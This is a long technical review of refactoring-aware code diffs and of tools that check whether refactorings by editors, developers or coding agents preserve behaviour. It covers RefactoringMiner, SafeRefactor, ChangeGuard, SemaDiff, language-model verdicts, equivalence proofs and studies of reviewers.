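Δ is the number of code tokens that a diff tool reports as added or deleted between two versions. If L and R differ by 40 tokens, and M and R by 32, the refactorings account for 1 − 32 ÷ 40, or 20%, of the difference, and the residual is 80%.

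Someya and colleagues first ran RefactoringMiner once on each pair. They then renamed methods and parameters by hand so that the names matched, and ran the tool repeatedly, applying the refactorings it detected, until it detected no more that they could apply. Finally, one of the researchers studied the remaining differences and compiled 67 more operations that preserve behaviour, which they also applied by hand.

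| Procedure | Average share explained | Average residual | Pairs explained completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner, one run | 20.0% | 80.0% | 2 |
| Matching names, repeated runs | 33.9% | 66.1% | 2 |
| 67 more operations | 77.5% | 22.5% | 53 |

Repeated runs help because one difference can hide another. In one pair, RefactoringMiner correctly reported a renamed method but treated two renamed parameters as removed and added. It also missed a variable that the new version had inlined (replaced with its value). After the researchers applied the first set of refactorings, RefactoringMiner found the inlined variable too.

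Most of the improvement came from the 67 operations, many of which are small rewrites that programmers wouldn't think of as refactoring. They include reversing a condition and swapping its branches, replacing one kind of loop with another, and removing unnecessary parentheses. RefactoringMiner's catalogue doesn't include these edits, so a display that removes only the refactorings it lists would leave them for the reviewer to check.

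The 80% isn't a good estimate of the residual in an ordinary pull request, because the pairs are not successive versions of the same method and may differ far more than code does before and after a typical refactoring. In the storage example, subtracting the extraction would ideally leave only the changed operator. The residual would be small if an agent only moved code, but could be large if it also reorganised loops and conditions.

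The 22.5% figure is probably too low for new code, even of the same kind, because the researcher derived the 67 operations from the same 100 pairs the team used to test them. The researcher also alone decided where the operations applied. The team checked each step with the dataset's tests, but acknowledges that these may miss some boundary conditions. Nobody has yet built a tool that applies the whole catalogue automatically, so the figure shows what might be possible.

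A reviewer also needs to check more than whether the outputs are equal. Nineteen of the operations concern Java's libraries, such as replacing `StringBuffer` with `StringBuilder`. The two classes build the same text, but only `StringBuffer` is safe for several threads to modify at once. A tool that always removed this replacement from the diff could hide a fault that appears only when threads share the object.

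Refactorings that span several commits also add to the residual. *RefFilter* attributes some of its tool's unnecessary warnings to them, because a detector that examines one commit at a time may see only part of a refactoring and not recognise it. Comparing the first and last versions in a pull request avoids the problem if the pull request contains every step.

A larger catalogue could make the residual more informative as well as shorter. One of the 67 operations is De Morgan's law, under which reversing a condition joined by "or" requires reversing both parts and changing "or" to "and". A tool that applied it could remove the correct reversal of `sf == null || sf.getParam() == null` from the diff. The faulty version, in which the agent doesn't change `||` to `&&`, wouldn't fit the law and would stay in the diff.

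But the conditions for each operation would have to be exact. The catalogue also includes replacing an inclusive comparison with an exclusive one, as when `n >= 1` becomes `n > 0` for a whole number. In `roomiest`, the agent changed `>=` to `>` without changing the other side of the comparison. A tool that recognised the new operator but didn't check the values on both sides would treat this as a refactoring and leave the bug out of the diff.

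## Which behaviour changes does a structural comparison miss?

Structural comparisons miss behaviour changes for three broad reasons. The tool may pair the wrong pieces of code, the affected code may be outside its scope, or the matched text may now mean something different. Exact conditions don't help in the first two cases. In the third, a reviewer can question the change only if the diff shows an edit.

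| Cause | What happens | Check that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The tool pairs code with the wrong counterpart, or shows a move as a deletion and an addition | Read the doubtful code in an ordinary line diff |
| Scope | The change affects a file, language or project that the tool doesn't compare | Build and test whatever depends on the changed code |
| Meaning, with a visible edit | The diff shows an edit that looks like harmless tidying | Compare the edit with what callers could expect from the old code |
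| Meaning, with no visible edit | The text is identical, but a name in it refers to something else | Look up what each name refers to before and after |

### Code with the wrong counterpart

GumTree's mappings are one-to-one, so when a programmer merges duplicated code, at least one old copy is left without its correct match. Such merges are common. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a study of 346,000 Extract Method refactorings, 25% of which were meant to remove existing duplication.

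When a change merges two copies of some code into one method, the tool may pair one of the old copies with unrelated new code. The display then looks like a finished comparison, and the reviewer may never compare that copy with the method that replaced it. If the two copies weren't quite identical, the reviewer could miss a change in what one of them did. Leaving the old copy unpaired can do less harm, because the reviewer sees it in red and the new method in green, and knows that the tool hasn't compared them.

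Splitting a statement causes a similar problem. A programmer might replace `long most = size;` with `long most = 0;` and assign `size` to `most` a few lines later. A tool that matches statements one to one can pair the old statement with only one of the new ones, and any code between the two new statements that reads `most` now gets 0 instead of `size`.

An ordinary line diff compensates for these failures because it lists every deleted and added line, regardless of how the structural tool has paired them. The reviewer can also search the old version for an unusual name from a block that the tool marks as new. Git's colouring of moved lines provides another quick check.

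### Files and projects outside the comparison

RefactoringMiner supports three languages, and PurityChecker handles only nine types of refactoring. Supporting another language takes more than a new parser. For example, some languages allow optional arguments, so counting a call's arguments doesn't always identify the function it refers to.

A configuration file can break a program even when nobody edits the file. Many Java frameworks read the name of a class from a configuration file and load that class when the program starts. If an agent moves the class to another package but leaves the old name in the file, the code compiles, but the program fails when it tries to load the class. The diff doesn't show the configuration file because the file hasn't changed. In a build file, changing one version number can replace a library that hundreds of methods use, but the diff shows only the number.

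Researchers have paid little attention to these cases. AlOmar and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of ways to preserve behaviour. One dealt with XML, a common format for configuration files, and one with reflection, in which a Java program looks up classes and methods by name as it runs. The studies most often covered Pull Up Method, Rename Method and Push Down Method, although programmers seldom pull methods up or push them down.

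A refactoring may also span several pull requests. Teams often add the new version of a function first and delete the old one later, so that callers can switch gradually. The first pull request contains only an addition and the last only a deletion, so a tool can't pair the two versions in either one. Comparing the code from before the first pull request with the code after the last one lets the tool pair them, but the comparison also includes everything else merged in the meantime.

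Behaviour changes are harder to find across several repositories, because a Git commit covers only one. Ayub and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 80% of the changes that break client programs are refactorings of a library's public interface. Maintainers can check for breakage directly by building the client programs with the new version and running their tests, but they don't know all of the library's users.

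### The `getTokenList` simplification

Apache Commons Text is a Java library for working with strings. Its class `StringTokenizer` splits a string into pieces, called tokens, and the method `getTokenList` returns them as a list. Ayub and colleagues show how a programmer shortened this method. The old version created a new `ArrayList`, copied the tokens into it and returned it. The programmer replaced those three statements with one call to Java's standard library, `return Arrays.asList(tokens);`.

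This looks like a simplification. The method keeps its name and return type, and it returns the same tokens in the same order. Code that only reads the list works as before.

But unlike the old code, `Arrays.asList` doesn't copy the tokens. Pai (2018), in *[PATCH] JDK-7033681*, proposed clearer documentation that describes the result as "a fixed-size list backed by the specified array". Here, that array is the tokenizer's internal store of tokens.

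Callers that add or remove a token now get an `UnsupportedOperationException`. Callers that replace a token get no error, but they also change the tokenizer. If the tokens are `red` and `blue` and a caller replaces `red` with `green` in its list, the tokenizer's `next` method will return `green` as the first token, because it reads from the same array. Sorting the list would reorder the tokenizer's tokens too. The exception shows which line failed, whereas an altered token may cause a problem much later in a different part of the program.

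The maintainers fixed the method in version 1.11.0, according to the October 2023 Apache Commons release notes. The current source code restores the copy with `return new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(tokens));`, and the comment above the method describes the result as "an independent modifiable list".

Better matching wouldn't have caught this bug, because even a line diff shows the whole edit. Ayub and colleagues describe the edit as inlining a variable, but strictly, inlining replaces a variable with its value, and the value of `list` was a newly created list. A reviewer who checked the edit against that definition would have noticed that the new list was gone.

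The reviewer would still have had to know that the difference mattered. Commons Text is a library, so many of the callers are in other people's projects, and reading the rest of the repository wouldn't show whether they modify the list. A written promise like the one in the comment is the best substitute for reading those callers' code. A test could check the promise by changing the returned list and then reading the tokens from the tokenizer again.

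### Expressions that run at a different time

Some edits look harmless because the refactoring seems to require them. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe a bug in the Extract Method command of the editor IntelliJ IDEA. The original code was:

```java
if (c)
    System.out.println(x[0]);
else
    System.out.println("ok");
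```

In their example, `c` is false and the array `x` is empty, so the program prints "ok". The command moved this code into a new method, `g(boolean c, Object y)`, which prints `y` where the old code printed `x[0]`. It replaced the old code with the call `g(c, x[0])`. Java evaluates arguments before calling a method, so the program now reads `x[0]` even when `c` is false, and crashes. Experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

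RefactoringMiner's matching technique would make this extraction look perfect, because substituting the argument `x[0]` for the parameter `y` makes the old and new text identical, as in the `createAddress` example. A purity check that uses the same substitution would probably accept the edit as part of the extraction.

Kim, Batory and Gligoric, in *Code Transformation Issues in Move-Instance-Method Refactorings*, found related faults in four Java editors. When an editor moves the method `m` from class `A` to class `B`, it has to rewrite every call to `m`, and the rewritten call may do something different:

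| Call before the move | Call after the move | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `new A().m(new B())` | `new B().m(new A())` | Java creates the two objects in the opposite order |
| `new A().m(new B())` | `new B().m()` | Java no longer creates an `A` object |
| `new A().m()` | `new A().b.m(new A())` | Java creates two `A` objects instead of one |
| `m(b)`, where `b` is null | `b.m(this)` | The call crashes |

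The first three matter only if creating an object has some other effect, such as writing to a file or taking the next number from a counter. Checking for such effects takes a lot of computation, which is one reason editors don't do it.

The editors check some conditions before they move a method. Kim and colleagues listed 20 conditions and found that Eclipse checked 18 of them, JDeveloper 11, IntelliJ IDEA nine and NetBeans eight. All four could still change a program's behaviour because of faults in how they rewrote the code. By early 2019, Kim and colleagues had reported 25 bugs in Eclipse's command for moving methods. Fifteen changed behaviour and ten caused compilation errors. Eclipse's developers had fixed six of the 25.

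Kim and colleagues suggest fixing this by storing each value in a variable, in the original order, before making the call. Their analysis also helps a reviewer decide which calls to check closely. Reading a plain variable has no side effects, so a rewritten call that uses only variables is fairly safe unless one of them may be null. A call that creates objects, reads from an array or calls other methods deserves more attention.

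Yasuhara and Hayashi (2026), in *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods*, give four conditions for moving a statement safely from one method to another:

- It uses the same data as before.
- It runs the same number of times.
- Its side effects are the same, and happen in the same order relative to any others they interact with.
- The program still compiles.

The conditions are also useful for other moves. In `secure_foo`, the call `foo(u)` previously did not run for a user without permission, but now it runs once, which breaks the second condition.

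Yasuhara and Hayashi built a tool that checks all the conditions except the one about side effects. They leave that one to the programmer, because a complete check would reject many harmless moves, such as those that only reorder debugging messages. In a case study of one project, the behaviour changes they observed came from reordered side effects. Their argument for the four conditions also doesn't cover some features of Java, including reflection, concurrency and the order in which arguments are evaluated. The first fault in the table above involves the evaluation order of arguments.

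### Identical text with a different meaning

If a method moves without any edit, a good diff shows it as one intact block of moved code. Gheyi and colleagues describe an Eclipse bug in which that display would mislead a reviewer. A minimal program with the same structure looks like this:

```java
class A {
    int k() { return 10; }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 20; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }
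}
class C extends B { }
```

Method `m` in class `B` calls `super.k()`, which runs the version of `k` in the parent class, `A`, so `m` returns 10. Eclipse's Push Down Method moves `m` to `C`, whose parent is `B`. There, `super.k()` runs `B`'s version of `k`, so `m` returns 20. A detector that reports Push Down Method is correct, but every token in the method matches, so the reviewer sees no edit inside it to question.

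Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 reported bugs in the refactoring commands of Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA. In 185 cases the resulting code didn't compile, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. The real share of behaviour changes is probably higher, since compilation errors are much easier to notice and report. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) cites earlier researchers who found 77 bugs by applying Eclipse's refactorings to five open-source Java projects, including JUnit and Apache Lucene. Many of these bugs were similar to the `super.k()` case.

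These are bugs in editors, so a coding agent that rewrites the text itself won't inherit them. But the agent also works without the checks that editors perform, and `super.k()` changes its meaning in `C` whether an editor or an agent moves it.

A tool can check for this kind of failure by comparing what the names refer to, which it can work out from the source code without running the program. *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) describes the goal as name binding preservation, which means that every reference leads to the same declaration before and after a refactoring. For `m`, the tool would report that `super.k()` used to refer to the method in `A` and now refers to the one in `B`. A diff could display that as a change even though the text is the same.

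Comparing references isn't always enough, because which version of a Java method runs is often decided only at run time. AlOmar and colleagues give an example of pulling the method `toString` up from the class `Salesman` to its parent, `Employee`. The program compiles, but the call `s.toString()` now runs a different implementation. The diff shows the method that moved, but a call whose result has changed may be in an unedited file. To find such calls, a tool would also have to compare which methods each class inherits before and after the move.

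Python programs need these checks even more, because Python has no compiler to reject a call to a missing method. *Bugs in the Shadows (2025)* lists reported bugs in Python refactoring commands, including one in which Rename Method left calls to the old name. In Java, such calls would normally stop the program from compiling, but a Python program fails only when it reaches one of them, which may be in code that rarely runs.

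Moving code can also break imports between files. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models (2026)* reports bugs in Rope, a refactoring library for Python, including one where Move Field introduced a circular dependency. If two Python files import each other, one may try to use a name from the other before it is defined, and the program may fail to start. The study recommends checking that all names and imports still resolve after a refactoring, and looking for circular dependencies after a move.

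Rope also had a bug that removed a comparison method. Python runs some methods that the calling code never names, such as a class's `__eq__` method when a program compares two objects with `==`. If a refactoring removes that method, `a == b` still runs, but by default it tests only whether `a` and `b` are the same object. Searching for `__eq__` wouldn't find the affected comparisons, so the study recommends checking separately for these special methods before a tool applies the refactoring.

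## Can tests or language models find what the comparison misses?

Running the code can reveal a behaviour change that the diff doesn't show. A developer can run the same tests on the old and new versions, and if the change is only a refactoring, the results should match. In the `super.k()` example, a test that expects `m` to return 10 passes before the move and fails after it, even though the text of `m` is identical.

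This method needs no mapping between old and new code, but it does need tests that run on both versions, reach the changed code and include an input on which the two versions behave differently. Choi and colleagues note that tools of this kind check whether behaviour is consistent but don't identify the refactoring.

### What a project's own tests catch

Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2024), in *ChangeGuard*, describe a mistake in Scrapy, a Python framework for collecting data from websites. The old code decided how many times to retry a failed request. It used a general limit unless the request had a limit of its own. A developer shortened this to one line:

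```python
retry_times = request.meta.get('max_retry_times') or self.max_retry_times
```

The developers described this as a simplification in the commit message. But Python's `or` treats 0 as false, so a request with its own limit of 0 got the general limit. Before the change, a limit of 0 had meant no retries. They noticed the mistake several days later and fixed it.

Gröninger and colleagues hand-labelled 224 edits to single functions in ten Python projects to find out how often existing tests catch such changes. Of these edits, 131 changed behaviour, and the projects' own tests gave different results for only ten, a recall of 7.6%.

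That figure understates how well the tests work. Of the 131 edits, 92 had no test results, often because the old version of the project no longer built. Where the tests ran, they caught ten of 39 edits, or about 26%. Developers also tend to run the tests before they commit, so many of the changes that the tests would have caught never reached the project's history. Similarly, a coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass has already removed the differences those tests can detect, so a reviewer who runs them again will learn little.

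### Methods that keep their signatures

Refactoring often breaks tests. If a programmer renames `getTokenList`, a test that calls the old name no longer compiles. The programmer can update the test, but then the two versions of the code don't run the same test, and the reviewer also has to check the edit to the test.

The Java tool SafeRefactor avoids this by testing only methods with the same signature in both versions. In *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, Soares, Gheyi and Massoni explain that it passes these methods to Randoop, which generates random tests for a set time, two seconds by default. SafeRefactor then runs the tests on both versions and reports any that give different results.

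In their example, class `A` has a method `k` that returns 1, and its subclass `B` overrides `k` to return 2. `B` also has a method `m`, which returns `super.k()`, and a public method `test`, which returns `m()`. Eclipse's Pull Up Method moves `m` to `A` and changes `super.k()` to `this.k()`. For an object of class `B`, `this.k()` runs `B`'s version of `k`, so `test` returns 2 instead of 1. SafeRefactor can't compare `m` directly because `m` belongs to a different class in each version, but it can call `test`. Of the 78 tests that Randoop generated, 64 passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

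Soares and colleagues used SafeRefactor to check 153,444 refactorings by Eclipse and two other tools, and found 63 bugs that changed behaviour. The programs were tiny and produced by a generator, and each method had a single `return` statement and at most one parameter. In *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, the SafeRefactor team also applied it to seven real refactorings, in programs of 3,000 to 100,000 lines. In a program that size, two seconds of random calls may never call the moved method with an input that reveals a change in behaviour. SafeRefactor also can't test moved code unless some method with an unchanged signature calls it.

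### Running one function on its own

ChangeGuard, a Python tool built by Gröninger and colleagues, runs the changed function without needing any code that calls it. It puts the old and new versions into one program and removes their parameters. When either version needs a missing value, a small neural model predicts what kind of value would fit, such as a number or a list, and ChangeGuard supplies one. Each version gets its own copy of the same value, so if one version changes a list, the other's copy stays the same.

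Renaming is a problem here too. If `data` has become `store`, both names must receive the same value, or the two versions will seem to behave differently. ChangeGuard therefore needs a list of renamed variables. Gröninger and colleagues wrote these lists by hand, but a structure-aware diff could supply them.

ChangeGuard runs the pair up to 300 times with different values. It compares the return values, changes to the arguments, printed output, exceptions and calls to outside functions. On the 224 edits, the results were:

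| Researchers' label | ChangeGuard: changes behaviour | ChangeGuard: probably preserves it | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour (131) | 91 | 12 | 28 |
| Preserves behaviour (93) | 27 | 48 | 18 |

This gives a precision of 77.1% and a recall of 69.5%, far above the recall of the projects' own tests. The researchers left out another 75 edits that they couldn't decide how to label, so the hardest cases are missing.

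In 21 of the 27 false alarms, the programmer had moved, removed or changed a call to another function. ChangeGuard replaces such calls with invented results, so it can't tell whether the call had any side effects, and it reports a behaviour change as a precaution. This is a problem for checking refactoring, which often moves calls. ChangeGuard also handles only edits within a single function, so it couldn't compare the old `choose` with the new `choose` and `roomiest` together.

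Gröninger and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to improve Python functions without changing their behaviour. ChangeGuard flagged 143 of the 258 edits, and 16 of the 30 flagged edits that the researchers checked by hand did change behaviour. This suggests that at least three in ten of GPT-4's edits were faulty. GPT-4 is an old model, but *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) found that all six models it tested had trouble preserving behaviour. It used differential fuzzing, which runs both versions of the code on many generated inputs and compares the results.

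### How SemaDiff writes its own callers

SemaDiff, the tool that Ayub and colleagues compared with PurityChecker, also tests changed code through callers that stay the same. If there are no suitable callers, it has a language model write one. It works in three steps:

1. SemaDiff analyses the syntax trees of both versions, finds the classes that call the modified code, and keeps those that the commit didn't change.
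2. GPT-5 receives the diff and writes an extra class that calls the modified code through public methods. This class has to compile with both versions. If it doesn't, SemaDiff asks for another.
3. GPT-5 receives the calling classes and the diff, and writes tests that should give different results if the commit changes behaviour. If the tests don't compile with both versions, SemaDiff sends back the error messages, up to three times. It then runs the tests on both versions and reports a behaviour change if any result differs.

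For example, a programmer working on Apache Commons Configuration renamed the private method `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. A test can't call the method directly because it is private, and its name differs between the two versions. GPT-5 wrote a class that calls the public method `getConfigurations`, which uses the private method in both versions. The class stores an array, replaces the first element of the original array, and returns the first element of the stored one. This could reveal whether the private method had stopped making a copy, which would be the same kind of mistake as the `getTokenList` bug.

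Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on the same 183 commits as PurityChecker, 95 of which change behaviour. Three of the researchers had labelled every commit independently, then met to settle 41 ambiguous cases.

SemaDiff found 53 of the 95 and raised no false alarms. The reported recall of 58.89% fits 53 out of the 90 behaviour-changing commits on which the tool ran. Out of all 95, it is 55.8%. The other reported rates imply these counts:

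| Researchers' label | Test results differ | Test results are the same | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour (95) | 53 | 37 | 5 |
| Preserves behaviour (88) | 0 | 86 | 2 |

The lack of false alarms isn't surprising. If the same test gives different results on two versions, the versions behave differently, unless the test is unreliable or checks internal details that don't count as behaviour.

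A clean result is much weaker evidence, because 37 of the 123 commits (30%) that SemaDiff classified as preserving behaviour changed it. GPT-5 hadn't written a test that exposed the difference. Some of the 37 may only add functionality, such as a new public method, and an ordinary test that calls the new method can't compile with the old version.

### What each part of SemaDiff contributes

Tests of the generated classes exposed over 98% of the behaviour changes that SemaDiff found, including about 85% that no other tests exposed. Tests of the projects' own calling classes exposed about 15%. In half the cases, nothing in the project called the modified code. All seven projects are libraries (jsoup for HTML, one for chess, and the rest general-purpose Apache libraries), so most of their callers are in other people's programs.

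Even when a project has a caller, that caller may be hard to test. In Apache Commons Net, a programmer edited a method that handles replies from a mail server. The existing caller reaches that method only after it has connected to a server, logged in and started fetching messages. The class GPT-5 generated calls the method directly. But a generated class may use the code in a way that no real program does, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the difference matters.

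The choice of language model made a large difference to recall but none to precision:

| What wrote the tests | Reported recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 50.00% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.67% | 100% |
| Randoop, instead of a language model | 37.9% | 100% |

The weaker models often failed before testing began because they couldn't produce a calling class that compiled. This happened on 80 of the 183 commits for Llama, 35 for DeepSeek and 8 for GPT-5.

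For the last row, Ayub and colleagues used the same calling classes but generated the tests with Randoop. It produced tests for only 100 commits, and the figures come from the best of five runs. The paper gives Randoop's overall accuracy as 34.9% in a table but about 22% in the text. Randoop's tests covered about half as many of the modified lines as GPT-5's did. SafeRefactor also relies on Randoop, so it would probably do poorly on commits like these.

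### A language model that reads only the diff

GPT-5 did better at finding behaviour changes when it ran no tests. Ayub and colleagues gave three language models each commit's address and diff, and asked whether the commit preserved behaviour. These counts follow from the recall and precision they report:

| Method | Behaviour changes found, of 95 | False alarms, of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff with GPT-5 | 53 | 0 |
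| GPT-5, verdict only | 87 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, verdict only | 82 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3, verdict only | 73 | 17 |

GPT-5 recognised 34 more behaviour changes than SemaDiff could demonstrate with tests that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 cleared 80 commits and was wrong about eight of them (10%), while SemaDiff was wrong about 30% of the commits it cleared. PurityChecker could judge only a few commits, and was wrong about ten of the 16 it cleared. Of the three, GPT-5 was the best guide to which refactorings a reviewer needs to read carefully.

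GPT-5 agreed with the final labels on 86.9% of the commits. The three researchers' first labels agreed with the final labels on 88.5% to 91.8%, but the researchers had an advantage because they helped decide the final labels. So GPT-5 did almost as well as a trained person working alone.

The comparison favours the verdicts because added functionality is easy to spot in a diff, where a new public method appears as added lines, but hard to expose with a test that must run on both versions. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the older commits in training. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap of 34 commits.

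### A verdict and a failing test

When GPT-5 reports a behaviour change without a test, the reviewer has to work out whether it is right. In this dataset, 16 of its 103 warnings were wrong, and the reviewer can't tell which from the verdicts alone. An explanation from the model may point to the right line, but a wrong explanation can be just as convincing.

In an example from Gheyi and colleagues, NetBeans inlined a variable and produced the expression `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`. This doesn't compile because the part in parentheses is a plain `int`, which has no methods in Java. GPT-5.4 said the code was valid in all five attempts, with a plausible but wrong explanation of how Java converts numbers to objects. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, was right every time. A reviewer who didn't know the rule couldn't tell from the two explanations which model was right, but could find out by compiling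 the code.

A failing test can settle a question about behaviour in the same way. For the `super.k()` bug, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that creates a `C` object and checks that `m` returns 10. The reviewer can read the test, then run it and see that it passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the test, and it doesn't matter whether that model shares the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code.

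Reviewers still need to read the test. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of 50 correct refactorings, and it wrongly flagged two. Both times it wrote a test that used reflection to reach a field, which ordinary callers wouldn't do. The test immediately shows a reviewer why the warning doesn't matter, while a reviewer who saw only the word "changed" would have to investigate.

Their main experiment used the 226 editor bugs described earlier. A model got credit for recognising a behaviour change only if it wrote a test that compiled and gave different results on the two versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, each did this for 40 of the 41 behaviour changes. GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-20B each did it for 38. A full run with GPT-5.4 cost about $0.79.

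These scores are far higher than SemaDiff's, but the task was much easier. The programs averaged 11 lines, and the bug reports had been public for years, some since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The results also depended on the settings. GPT-5.4's score fell from 38 to 24 when the researchers set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

### Which callers count

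The August 2026 study *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* shows how much a model's score depends on what counts as a behaviour change. The researchers gave models only the diffs from 217 refactorings that the Python tool Rope had applied to TextBlob, a language-processing library. A Python developer with ten years' experience judged the same diffs and found 64 behaviour changes, 52 of them from Inline Method.

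| Model | Behaviour changes found, of 64 | Flagged but harmless according to the developer, of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, majority of three runs | about 58 | about 29 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, one run | 64 | 133 |

The study reports a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.91 for GPT-OSS-20B, which fit the approximate counts in the table. The model gave the same answer in all three runs for only 78% of the refactorings.

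GPT-5.2 missed nothing, and it caught some subtle faults. In one case, Rope had extracted a value into a new function but placed the function below the class that uses it:

```python
class TSV(DelimitedFormat):
    delimiter = extracted_method()

def extracted_method():
    return "\t"
```

Python runs the class body before `extracted_method` exists, so the file fails to load. GPT-OSS-20B missed this error, but GPT-5.2 explained it correctly.

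But GPT-5.2 flagged 197 of the 217 refactorings, so a reviewer would have almost as much to read as before. Based on the developer's labels, its precision was 32%, compared with 29% for flagging everything. The study itself doesn't report a precision for GPT-5.2, because the developer judged only what the diff showed, while the model also considered code elsewhere.

Some of those 133 warnings were reasonable. Rope had removed the method `upper` from the class `WordList`, and the developer considered this harmless because nothing in the diff called it. GPT-5.2's output warned that any other program that called the method would now fail, which is a real risk because TextBlob is a library. Other warnings were true but not much use. One, for instance, was that an extracted function added a new public name to its file, which is a normal result of extracting a function. The prompt in this study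 defined behaviour broadly, including any state visible from outside, so a reviewer could probably avoid many of these warnings by specifying in the prompt which callers matter.

The study's labels come from one person and one project, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The bugs are better established. The researchers traced the behaviour changes to 13 distinct bugs in Rope and reported them all, and Rope's developers accepted 12.

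All the models in these tests are also out of date. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and the tested version of GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. Current models would probably write better tests and give better verdicts. SemaDiff's recall was higher with stronger models, so its method can probably do better than 53 out of 95.

### Proofs of equivalence

Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. Formal equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions agree on every input within a stated scope. No general procedure can decide this for all programs, so the tools restrict the question. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three versions of it:

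- **Full equivalence:** the old and new versions finish on the same inputs and always return the same outputs.
- **Partial equivalence:** they agree on every input for which the old version finishes.
- **Conditional equivalence:** they agree wherever the old version already had some chosen property, such as running without a memory error. Elsewhere the new version may differ, which leaves room for a bug fix.

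The tool checks C code for a form of conditional equivalence and compares only the outputs that matter to a particular caller. In the paper's example, the function `shrink` should reduce the width and height of a box by 2, but the old version reduces only the width, and a programmer fixes it. The caller `usable_width` reads only the width, so the fix doesn't affect it, even though the two versions of `shrink` aren't fully equivalent.

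To prove this, a language model proposes a contract, a short statement of what the old function guarantees. Here the contract is that the new width equals the old width minus 2, and it leaves the height open. A verifier then checks two things:

1. Every run of the old function satisfies the contract.
2. For every input in scope, any output that the contract allows agrees with the new function's output on the width.

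The contract always allows the old function's real output, so that output must also agree with the new function's. If the model proposes a false contract, the first check rejects it. The reviewer has to trust the verifier but, as with a failing test, doesn't have to trust the model.

On EqBench-C, a collection of paired C programs, the tool never proved two programs equivalent when they weren't. It also found nine pairs that the collection wrongly labels as equivalent. A failed proof is much less informative, because a loose contract may allow outputs that the old function never produces. The guarantee also covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so a proof would not rule out an edit that makes the new version run forever.

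In the storage example, a tool of this kind could compare the old and new `choose` without matching `roomiest` to anything. If it worked for Java, it should fail to prove the two versions equivalent and report a case where a directory has exactly enough free space. The reviewer could turn that case into a test.

Size is the main obstacle. A check of the whole program analyses each function again at every call, which takes too much computation as the code grows. Charalambous and colleagues avoid this by analysing each function once and using its contract at every call. But somebody has to decide which outputs matter, and that is difficult for a library.

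*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes REM2.0, a tool that extracts Rust code into a new function and then tries to prove that the program still does the same thing. It translates both versions into the language of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The developer doesn't have to write contracts or annotations, and the tool's designers wanted the check to be fast enough to run inside a code editor. Such a proof would have ruled out the changed operator in `roomiest`, but it covers only one extraction at a time, and an agent's pull request may contain dozens of refactorings mixed with deliberate changes.

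## Do people review better with a refactoring-aware view?

Reviewers tend to like refactoring-aware views, which also give them fewer lines to read. But the main studies of these views didn't measure how many mistakes reviewers found, which is the outcome that matters most for overseeing agents' code.

In a tangled pull request, a reviewer has to work out which lines have only moved before judging the rest. A refactoring-aware view does this sorting, which should leave the reviewer more time and concentration for the remaining changes. In the storage example, the reviewer could go straight to the changed operator. This benefit is plausible, but it depends on how people use the view, which a tool's accuracy figures don't measure.

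### Lines, time and opinions

In *Refactoring-aware code review*, Ge, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) first asked 35 developers about reviewing refactored code. Brito and Valente (2021) report in *RAID* that 33 of them thought refactoring can slow down the review of other changes, and 32 thought automatic detection could help. Ge and colleagues then built ReviewFactor, which separates refactorings from other changes so that a reviewer can deal with one at a time. On two open-source projects, it detected refactorings with 92.5% precision and 94.2% recall. These results cover developers' opinions and the tool's accuracy, but not how many lines people read, how long they took or what defects they found.

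ReviewFactor found refactorings in 39% of the commits, but the refactorings made up only 4.6% of the changed lines. Hiding them all would have saved little reading on average, though it could have saved a lot in the few commits that were mostly restructuring.

Brito and Valente tested their own tool, RAID, which adds an "R" button to GitHub's diff beside each refactoring that RefDiff detects. Clicking the button opens a window with the old and new code side by side and the differences highlighted. Eight developers at a company that makes software for musical products used RAID in their daily work for three months in 2020. Their teams opened 325 pull requests, 84 of which contained refactorings.

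The trial measured lines displayed, time and opinion. The median number of added and deleted lines displayed fell from 14.5 to 2 for a moved function and from 113 to 55 for an extracted function. The reduction for moved functions is less helpful than it sounds, because a typical one was only about seven lines long and a reviewer could have compared the two copies by eye. Brito and Valente also didn't measure how many of the displayed lines reviewers read.

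The trial measured how long the window stayed open, with a median of 3.6 seconds for a moved function and 8.7 for an extracted one. Brito and Valente have no times for the same code in GitHub's ordinary diff, so the trial can't show that RAID saved time. A reviewer who closed the window after three or four seconds may have seen that nothing important had changed, or may have just trusted the tool. All eight developers considered RAID an improvement on GitHub's diff, and one reported that it had missed some refactorings.

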